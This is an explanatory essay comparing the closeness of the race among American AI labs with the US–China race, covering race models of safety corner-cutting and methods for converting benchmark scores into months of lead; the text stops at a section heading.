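# Which AI race is closer: American labs against each other, or the United States against China?

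## The two races and what it means for one to be closer

Companies such as OpenAI are competing in two races at once to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The intra-US race is a commercial one among a handful of American companies that sell rival models, often to the same customers. In the US–China race, the best American developers compete against the best Chinese ones, with a government behind each side.

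Closeness matters because researchers who model technology races predict that a developer will do less safety work when a rival is just behind it. This is usually called corner-cutting, which means reducing or skipping safety work to develop or release sooner. Suppose a company has set aside eight weeks to test whether a new model would help an amateur break into computer networks. In week two, a rival announces a launch date. The company stops testing in week three, before trying most of the planned attacks, and releases the model. This is corner-cutting even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the company cut testing short in response to its rival's launch date.

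Full precautions slow a developer down, as in that example, or reduce its model's performance. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). This loss of time or performance is the safety cost, and it is harder for a developer to accept when its rivals are closer.

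### The developers

Five American developers matter most as of December 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini 4 models. SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse.

On the Chinese side, Moonshot is a Beijing startup. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model challenged American models at a lower cost and upset stock markets. Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spinoff now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. The last two are large internet companies: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes Doubao.

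Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, while the leading American labs guard theirs as trade secrets, as Luong (2026) explained in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. There are exceptions on both sides. Meta published the weights of its older Llama models. Amazon published those of a model named Ergo on December 1, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

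Many published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, and readers can easily mistake them for comparisons of China with the United States. The two comparisons differ whenever a Chinese lab keeps its best model closed or an American lab releases a strong open-weight model.

### Frontier, gap and lag

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models. Each test has its own frontier, so researchers combine many tests into an index to get a single overall one. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from a model's results on many benchmarks.

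In November 2026 the two indexes agreed on the top two models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the same two models led the ECI. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark covering eleven fields from chip design to law. The leader varies even more across individual tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index in October, six models led at least one of its nine tests. The one Chinese model among them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line.

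A capability gap is the difference between two developers' best models on a stated measure, expressed in points or time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in 2026 trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or four months. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A lag is a gap in time, and there are two ways to define it. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 on December 3 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so that was the lag. It had been 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew by 29 days because 29 days had passed. A backward-looking lag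 grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops.

This kind of lag also doesn't measure how far the leader has moved since. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Fable had scored 500, the gap in points would have been more than five times as large, but the lag would still have been 93 days.

The forward-looking lag is how many months the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. Here, that is the time until Moonshot has a model that scores 368. Until that happens, any figure for this lag is a forecast.

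### Three ways for a race to be close

People who call a race close may mean that the follower is only a few months behind, that its score is only slightly lower, or that the lead keeps changing hands. Take an invented race between two developers, with the figures as they stand at the end of each year:

| | Difference in score | Leader's recent pace | Backward-looking lag | Changes of leader during the year |
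| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 3 points | 0.5 points a month | 6 months | 0 |
| Year 2 | 5 points | 1.25 points a month | 4 months | 5 |
| Year 3 | 8 points | 4 points a month | 2 months | 0 |

The lag here is the difference in score divided by the leader's pace. This is only approximate for real leaders, which advance in jumps with each release. The three ways of measuring closeness give different answers, all of them correct. By score, the follower is falling further behind, from 3 points to 5 to 8. In months, it is catching up, because the leader now covers 8 points in the time it once took to cover 1. By changes of leader, the race was closest in year 2.

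The right meaning of "closer" depends on the question. The lag in months matters most directly for safety work, because it is roughly the time a leader could spend on extra testing before the follower reaches the leader's present level. Customers notice the difference in score. Frequent changes of leader affect what companies expect, since a firm that has lost and regained first place several times in a year has reason to think its next release will decide who leads, whatever the current gap.

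Changes of leader are also hard to count because the leader can depend on which index is used. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on one index. But Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led on the ECI, 166 to 164.

### One list of labs, two gaps

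The intra-US gap is the distance from the first American firm to the second, and the US–China gap is the distance from the best American firm to the best Chinese one. As long as an American firm leads the world, both gaps start from the same model. Measured by these gaps, the intra-US race is closer if the firm ranked second in the world is American, and the US–China race is closer if it is Chinese.

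Unlike in the invented race, gaps in points and backward-looking lags in months cannot rank the followers in opposite orders here. With one leader, one index and one date, the follower with the higher score always has a backward-looking lag no longer than the other's. Forward-looking lags could still reverse the order, since the follower that is further back may be improving faster.

On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index the list looks like this, with one model for each company:

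| Place | Developer | Country | Model | Score | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | closed |
| 2 | OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | closed |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | closed |
| 4 to 6 | Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | published |
| below Moonshot | DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | published |
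| below Moonshot | Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | published |

Anthropic's score comes from Artificial Analysis' model page, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's score of 62 adds GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point gain to GPT-6 Astra's 57. The American figures date from November and the Chinese ones from late October. Between those dates, the score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58 to 59, so a one-point difference means little. The gaps compared here are larger, with OpenAI about 3 points behind Anthropic and Moonshot 19 behind.

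Moonshot's exact place depends on Meta and SpaceXAI. In October only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50, so Meta's best, Muse Wonder Full, scored 50 or less. That model was slightly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA, a test of real work tasks, by 1857 to 1846, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The most recent comparison of SpaceXAI with Moonshot is from August, when Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model and just ahead of Kimi K3, then Moonshot's flagship. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came out after the October scores and could change the Chinese part of the list.

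The best Chinese lab has moved up and down this list all year. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Those rankings exaggerate the fall because they count models, and one company can hold several places. The newer models above Kimi K3 came from four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI), so Moonshot was about fifth among developers.

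For a few days in October, a Chinese model may even have been in second place. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported its score on the older version of the index as 55. That was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. However, 字母榜 also placed Meta's model above Kimi, which would have put an American model second. Four days later Artificial Analysis switched to its new set of tests. The models hadn't changed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46 while GPT-6 Astra stood at 57, and Kimi's distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

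### Why the order matters now

The question became urgent in September 2026, when heads of American labs called for slower progress at the frontier. The Chinese technology site DoNews noted sarcastically, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models in September and October while calling for a slowdown.

Whether firms can safely join a slowdown depends on who their closest rivals are. In July, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the American lead as having shrunk from years to months and then seemingly to weeks. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) If the lead is only a few weeks, a pause by American firms alone could put a Chinese developer ahead before the pause had achieved much. An agreement among a few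 American companies would remove much of the competitive pressure if their nearest rivals are also American.

Deciding between these pictures starts with choosing a measure, since that choice alone can shift the answer by months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The next step is to estimate both gaps on the chosen measure and correct the estimates, above all for unreleased models, because a lab may have reached a score in private well before the public record shows it. It makes sense only then to weigh closeness against the other things that make a race dangerous, such as how much each side fears the other's winning. Two firms a month apart may cut fewer corners than two governments a year apart if only the governments would find a rival's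 success intolerable.

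## Why a smaller lead can mean less safety

The best-known argument that close races are unsafe is a short mathematical model. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much care teams would take while racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Many later models of AI races extend or challenge it. The model is directly relevant to comparing the intra-US race with the US–China race because it combines how close the rivals are and how much they mind losing in a single ratio.

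### The model

Each team has a capability, c, which measures how quickly it could build the AI with no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 runs a 20% risk of disaster.

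A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, a team gets 0.7 if a rival wins safely.

Enmity is a comparison, so it depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how much the rivals dislike each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the disaster could be something less than human extinction, such as an accident after which governments ban the technology. A company that dreads losing its market might have a high enmity if the disaster is a ban, but an enmity close to 0 if it is extinction.

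Enmity also depends on who the rival is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the example of the atomic bomb in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. The American government ignored some of its scientists' safety concerns because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. It would presumably have accepted less risk in a race against Britain.

### How far the leader cuts

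Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the most capable team the leader, the next one the runner-up, and the difference between their capabilities the lead, L. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the runner-up can get in front by taking fewer. Whether it wants to depends on two payoffs:

1. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety.
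2. To win instead, the runner-up has to make up for the capability it lacks, so its own safety must be just under s − L.
3. Winning in this way is worth just under s − L, because that is the chance that the runner-up's AI works.
4. Undercutting therefore pays if s − L is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > L/e.

The leader can't keep its safety above L/e without losing the race, so it chooses s = min(1, L/e). Its safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, which is full safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it more briefly, noting that at this level the runner-up's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

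Here is the runner-up's choice with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.3:

| Leader's safety | Runner-up's payoff if it lets the leader win | Runner-up's payoff if it undercuts | Does it undercut? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 | indifferent |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | no |

If both teams start with full precautions, the runner-up can get ahead by cutting its own slightly. The leader then cuts its own to get back in front, and this continues until the leader is taking only a third of full precautions. The leader wins, as it would have if both had taken full precautions, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to two thirds.

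Strictly, the argument only sets an upper limit on the leader's safety. A runner-up that is certain to lose gives up nothing by dropping all its precautions, and the leader would then have to cut its safety to L to stay ahead. Adding some luck to the model removes this ambiguity, because a runner-up that might win by chance has a reason to care about its own safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the race then has only one equilibrium. As the role of luck approaches zero, the leader's safety approaches min(1, L/e) and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. In the example, the runner-up's safety approaches 0.7 × 0.33, or 0.23, which is exactly the level at which it draws even with the leader in the race.

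Other leads and enmities give these results:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | any above 0 | 0 | 100% |

A lead of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.3 is exactly as dangerous as a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.9. So a smaller lead means less safety only if enmity stays the same.

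Teams can also change the ratio by reducing enmity. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by each firm to give away part of its winnings. If firms pledged half the prize to causes they all valued as highly as their own profits, enmity would halve, and the leader's safety in the first row would rise from one third to two thirds.

### From the ratio to months

Comparing a lead of 0.1 with a real lead requires knowing its unit. In the score c − s, going from no precautions to full precautions lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability. A real lead can therefore be measured as a fraction of the time full precautions would take. If they would take ten months, a two-month lead counts as 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is then 0.4, so the leader spends four of the ten months on precautions.

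Those four months are the two-month lead divided by the enmity of 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the leader would spend exactly its lead, two months, on precautions, and with an enmity of 0.2 it could spend all ten. The time needed for full precautions doesn't change how many months the leader can spend on them, but it determines how much protection those months provide. Four months is enough if full precautions take four months, but only a fifth of the time needed if they take twenty. A given lead therefore provides less protection as models get harder to make safe.

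The conversion assumes that each month of precautions removes the same amount of risk. This is doubtful, because the first weeks of testing may well reveal the worst problems. The conversion also defines the lead as how much later the runner-up would finish if neither team took precautions. A lag measured from past progress is a reasonable estimate of that lead only while the gap is stable.

### Several rivals with different enmity

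Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned different levels as a possible refinement. With equal enmity, only the runner-up matters, because the other teams are further behind and no more hostile. But if an American lab leads, its American and Chinese rivals may feel very differently about losing to it. The condition below, which is not in the paper, extends its result to that case.

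Each rival makes the same calculation as the runner-up did, using its own distance from the leader and its own enmity. The leader has to deter all of them, so the rival with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity sets its safety. Take an invented case with a safety cost of ten months:

| Rival | Months behind | Lead | Enmity | Lead ÷ enmity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
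| Chinese | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The Chinese rival is four times as far behind as the American one, but its enmity is 4.5 times as high, so it sets the leader's safety, at 0.44. If it were five months behind, its ratio would rise to 0.56 and the American rival would set the leader's safety instead, at 0.50.

In general, a more distant rival matters more only if its enmity exceeds the nearer rival's by a greater factor than its distance does. Enmity is at most 1, so if the best Chinese lab is six times as far behind the leader as the second American lab, it can be the binding rival only if the American lab's enmity is below one sixth. (The ratio is about six in Artificial Analysis scores, but it may be quite different in months.) The one-sixth threshold still holds if enmity can exceed 1, as it would for a rival that preferred a disaster to losing. No team can take fewer than zero precautions,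 so a leader with a lead of L can always maintain a safety level of L without being overtaken.

In the extension, only the followers' enmity affects safety, so an American leader's own fear of a Chinese victory has no effect on how safe it is. The most capable team always wins in this version of the model, so it has nothing to fear. If the leader can lose through bad luck, its own fear of losing also lowers its safety.

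### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum and averaged the risk over all the draws. A high maximum means that skill usually decides the race, and a low one means that risk-taking does. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

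| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand. In that case, each of n teams gives itself a 1 in n chance of winning. Cutting its safety by a small amount raises that chance by the amount cut divided by the maximum capability, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. The cut also adds risk if the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s equals the maximum capability divided by e × n, which is 1 for two teams here and 0.4 for five. Two teams that know they are level have a much stronger reason to cut safety, because each knows that the smallest cut would decide the race.

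Public knowledge isn't always more dangerous than private knowledge, even in the original model. With two teams and both the enmity and the maximum at 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own. Private knowledge is worse in more cases when luck also affects who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when small advantages are likely to decide the race. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was the most dangerous condition when an advantage of 0.1 in score gave at least about a 65% chance of winning. With more luck than that, private knowledge was worse.

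Their historical example is the race for intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. AI developers are somewhere between private and public knowledge, because they can test one another's released models but can only guess at the unreleased ones.

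The number of teams matters mostly because it changes the lead. When teams know everyone's capability, the average gap between the top two is the maximum capability divided by n + 1, where n is the number of teams. In the table's example, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. More recent models also link more competitors to less safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. The original paper has one exception, in which adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill decides the race. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and the winner among five is rarely weak.

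### Rivals that are too far behind

In this model, a rival stops mattering once the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Economists found a similar cut-off in the 1980s in models of patent races, where firms spend money to be first with an invention. The patent models leave out disasters, so they are about effort rather than safety, but they help explain when a laggard puts any pressure on a leader.

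*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that need a fixed number of steps to reach a patent. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. When the firms are level and near the end, both take two steps. A firm one step behind randomly either quits or takes two steps, and the leader sometimes takes two steps to protect itself. A firm two steps behind quits at once, and the leader slows to one step per period. The follower quits because even if it took two steps to the leader's one, it would still be one step behind, where its expected profit is zero.

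Harris and Vickers found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty about progress in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the result was more gradual. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

The best Chinese labs haven't been discouraged in this way, since Moonshot and Alibaba both released new flagship models this autumn. An American leader therefore has to worry about them as well as its domestic rivals. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower might stay in the race because it could leapfrog the leader through a lucky breakthrough or catch up before the leader notices. Both seem realistic in AI, where labs develop models in private for months. A lab that can make money from second or fifth place has another reason to continue, which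 is absent from a patent race because the loser gets nothing.

A laggard that stays in the race may also be more reckless than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind in a laboratory race were more likely to choose unsafe development.

### The limits of the model

Some of the model's precision comes from assumptions that don't fit AI companies well, such as that each team moves only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that this leaves out whether rivals can observe one another and coordinate over time. Real developers release several models a year and can respond to what others do, so a leader might slow down if the runner-up does too. But developers can also retaliate, so moving repeatedly doesn't guarantee more safety.

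The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Two level teams therefore take no precautions even when there is almost no enmity between them, which is hard to believe of any real company. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that nobody knows the research process well enough for the best performer to be certain of winning. In their version, a small cut in safety improves a team's odds only slightly, and if luck matters enough, both sides take full precautions even when they are level. The ratio of lead to enmity is therefore most reliable late in a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

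Luck weakens the link between closeness and danger, and in some models very high enmity reverses it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on races between states in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This makes the rule that closer races are more dangerous hard to apply to the United States and China, because enmity is more likely to be high between them than between American labs.

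Finally, teams in the model don't learn. They know from the start how much risk each precaution removes, and safety work on one AI doesn't help with the next. Real developers find new failures as they test, and they can reuse methods that worked. If a leader uses its two-month lead well, it may cut the time needed for full precautions from ten months to eight, so the same lead counts for more. If testing uncovers a new problem, full precautions take longer and the lead counts for less, even though the runner-up is no closer.

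## How to turn test scores into months of lead

The race models require a lead in months, but tests only produce scores. To convert scores into months, a researcher needs a scale that covers both developers and a record of when the leader passed each point on it. Several such scales exist, and they can give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart, but they score about the same on one of these scales.

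### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are models and the questions are whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is higher if the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis gives the formula for a model's expected score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x). With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

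| Capability minus difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The third model is as capable as A and one unit less capable than B, so B is one unit ahead of A.

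Epoch AI does this for roughly 200 models and 50 benchmarks, finding the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, so the index relies heavily on indirect comparisons like the one above.

Every score also depends on all the others, and old scores change when new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.35 points in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models and 161.71 in the data from September, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 went from 151.60 to 151.00. The gap grew by about three points, although neither model had changed. All the scores in a calculation therefore have to come from the same version of the index.

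### Two ways to calculate a lag

The first step is to fix the set of models. "The leader" can mean one company or all American developers together, and the follower's best model may or may not have to be open-weight. The next step is to list the leader's record scores with their dates. These are the latest records on the ECI in the Epoch AI data from September, counting every developer:

| Date | Model | Score |
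| --- | --- | --- |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 |

Date matching measures how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current best score. For example, if a hypothetical follower's best model on August 1 scores 158.5, and the leader first reached that level on March 5, the backward-looking lag is 149 days, or about five months.

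The other method divides the score gap by the leader's usual pace. Epoch AI found that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. The follower is 3.98 points behind Claude Fable 5, or 3.4 months at that pace.

Date matching uses what actually happened, but a small change in score can change the result a lot. If the follower had scored a tenth of a point higher, at 158.6, GPT-5.4 Pro would no longer have matched it, and the lag would run from April 23, making it seven weeks shorter. The trend estimate would barely have changed, from 3.4 months to 3.3, but it depends on choosing the right pace. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gap would be eight months.

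### Why eight points can mean seven months or four

In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier on the ECI. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months. But Epoch AI compared the dates when frontier and open-weight models reached the same scores, and got four months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for what counts as a match. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch AI drew many random samples from them and refitted the index to each one. An open model counted as matching an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under this rule, an open model can "match" a closed model that is very probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

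The remaining month of difference isn't surprising, because the trend method spreads progress evenly over the year, while date matching measures it in jumps from one release to the next. The pace and the gap also come from different versions of the index.

Six months is the better estimate of how long ago the frontier was at the open models' level. Four months is closer to a lower limit, since that estimate resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. The 5% rule also makes the lag look shorter when the follower's scores are noisy, because noisier scores are more likely to come out ahead by chance.

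### The error band in months

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each score. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.48, with an interval from 159.33 to 165.76. At 14 points a year, that interval spans five and a half months, with 2.7 months below the central estimate and 2.8 above it.

So the order of models with close scores is uncertain. Claude Fable 5 is 0.77 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, which converts to 20 days, far less than the error in either score. The band for the leading model has also widened since the spring of 2025. Claude Fable 5's band is twice as wide as that of o3, a model from that April, probably because few tests are hard enough to tell the newest models apart.

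A lag is estimated from two models' scores, and both scores have errors. If the errors were independent and equally large, the error in the difference would be about 1.4 times the error in one score, or roughly four months either way. But the two models share many tests, so part of the error cancels out. Epoch AI therefore compares the models within each random sample instead of comparing their published intervals. For the average gap of 8 points, it reports an interval from 7 to 11, which is six to nine months at the usual pace.

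### Votes, averages and government tests

The website Arena ranks models by human votes. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players predicts how often each will win. If the leader is 39 points ahead, the standard formula gives it this chance of winning a vote:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

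Voters would prefer the leader's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons and the follower's in 44, if ties are left out.

The 39-point lead can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of the follower's rating, because the rating scale has no true zero. If the follower's rating were 1,450, the lead would be 2.7%, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions. A percentage does make sense for the odds of winning, which do have a zero, as Lewis points out. Here they are 56 to 44, so the leader's odds are about 25% better than even.

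A rating difference doesn't convert to a fixed number of months either. The lag is the time since the leader first had a model with the follower's present rating. It shows how far the follower trails in popularity with voters, who may like a confident, well-written answer without noticing an error in it. Most of them couldn't judge which model did better on a hard proof or a large piece of software.

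The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler, a weighted average of test scores. Anyone can see what went into it, but the result depends on which tests are chosen and how they are weighted. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, fell in October when the tests changed. A lag calculated by comparing one model's score from before that change with another's from after it would be worthless. The company's separate Progress Index is better suited to measuring lags because it is designed for comparisons over time.

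The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does its own testing of Chinese models. It can give both countries' models the same tests under the same conditions and keep some of the questions private so developers can't train on them. But outsiders can't check private questions, and CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race. It also evaluates only selected models, so its results aren't a continuous record of either side's progress.

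### Time horizons

The research group METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to the figures in Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes.

Horizons grow by doubling, so the lag between two models depends on the ratio of their horizons, not the difference in minutes. Going from 293 to 719 minutes takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months if the leader's horizon doubles every four months. Anthropic released the two models with these horizons ten weeks apart, which shows how rough the trend method is for a single pair.

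The result can also depend on odd details of the test. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks. If it had passed them all, its horizon would have been about 25% lower, because the curve would have been steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. At a doubling every four months, that drop equals almost two months of progress.

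METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, so a lead in time horizons is mainly a lead in well-defined software tasks. METR has repeatedly warned against reading more into it.

### Pretraining loss

All the measures so far test finished models. Pretraining loss measures an earlier stage, when a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. It is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a way to compare developers. Loss has stayed useful longer than most benchmarks, many of which have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

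Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

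1. Loss misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3.
2. A developer can make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker, for example by changing how it trains, and so stay under a limit at almost no cost.
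3. A limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

The first drawback is the most serious for measuring a lag. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but GPT-4o scores only 127 on Anthropic's index. If a follower had just reached GPT-4o's level while the leader had o3, a comparison of losses would show no lag. The second drawback could also make a leader seem closer to its rivals than it is.

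Losses from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI measured its losses on text from its own code, which other companies don't have. Anthropic also used its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The units differ too. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split a word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers the average error per token, so a direct comparison would put Anthropic too far ahead (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Measuring the error per character on a shared text would solve both problems, but the companies would have to agree on the text.

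### When progress speeds up or stalls

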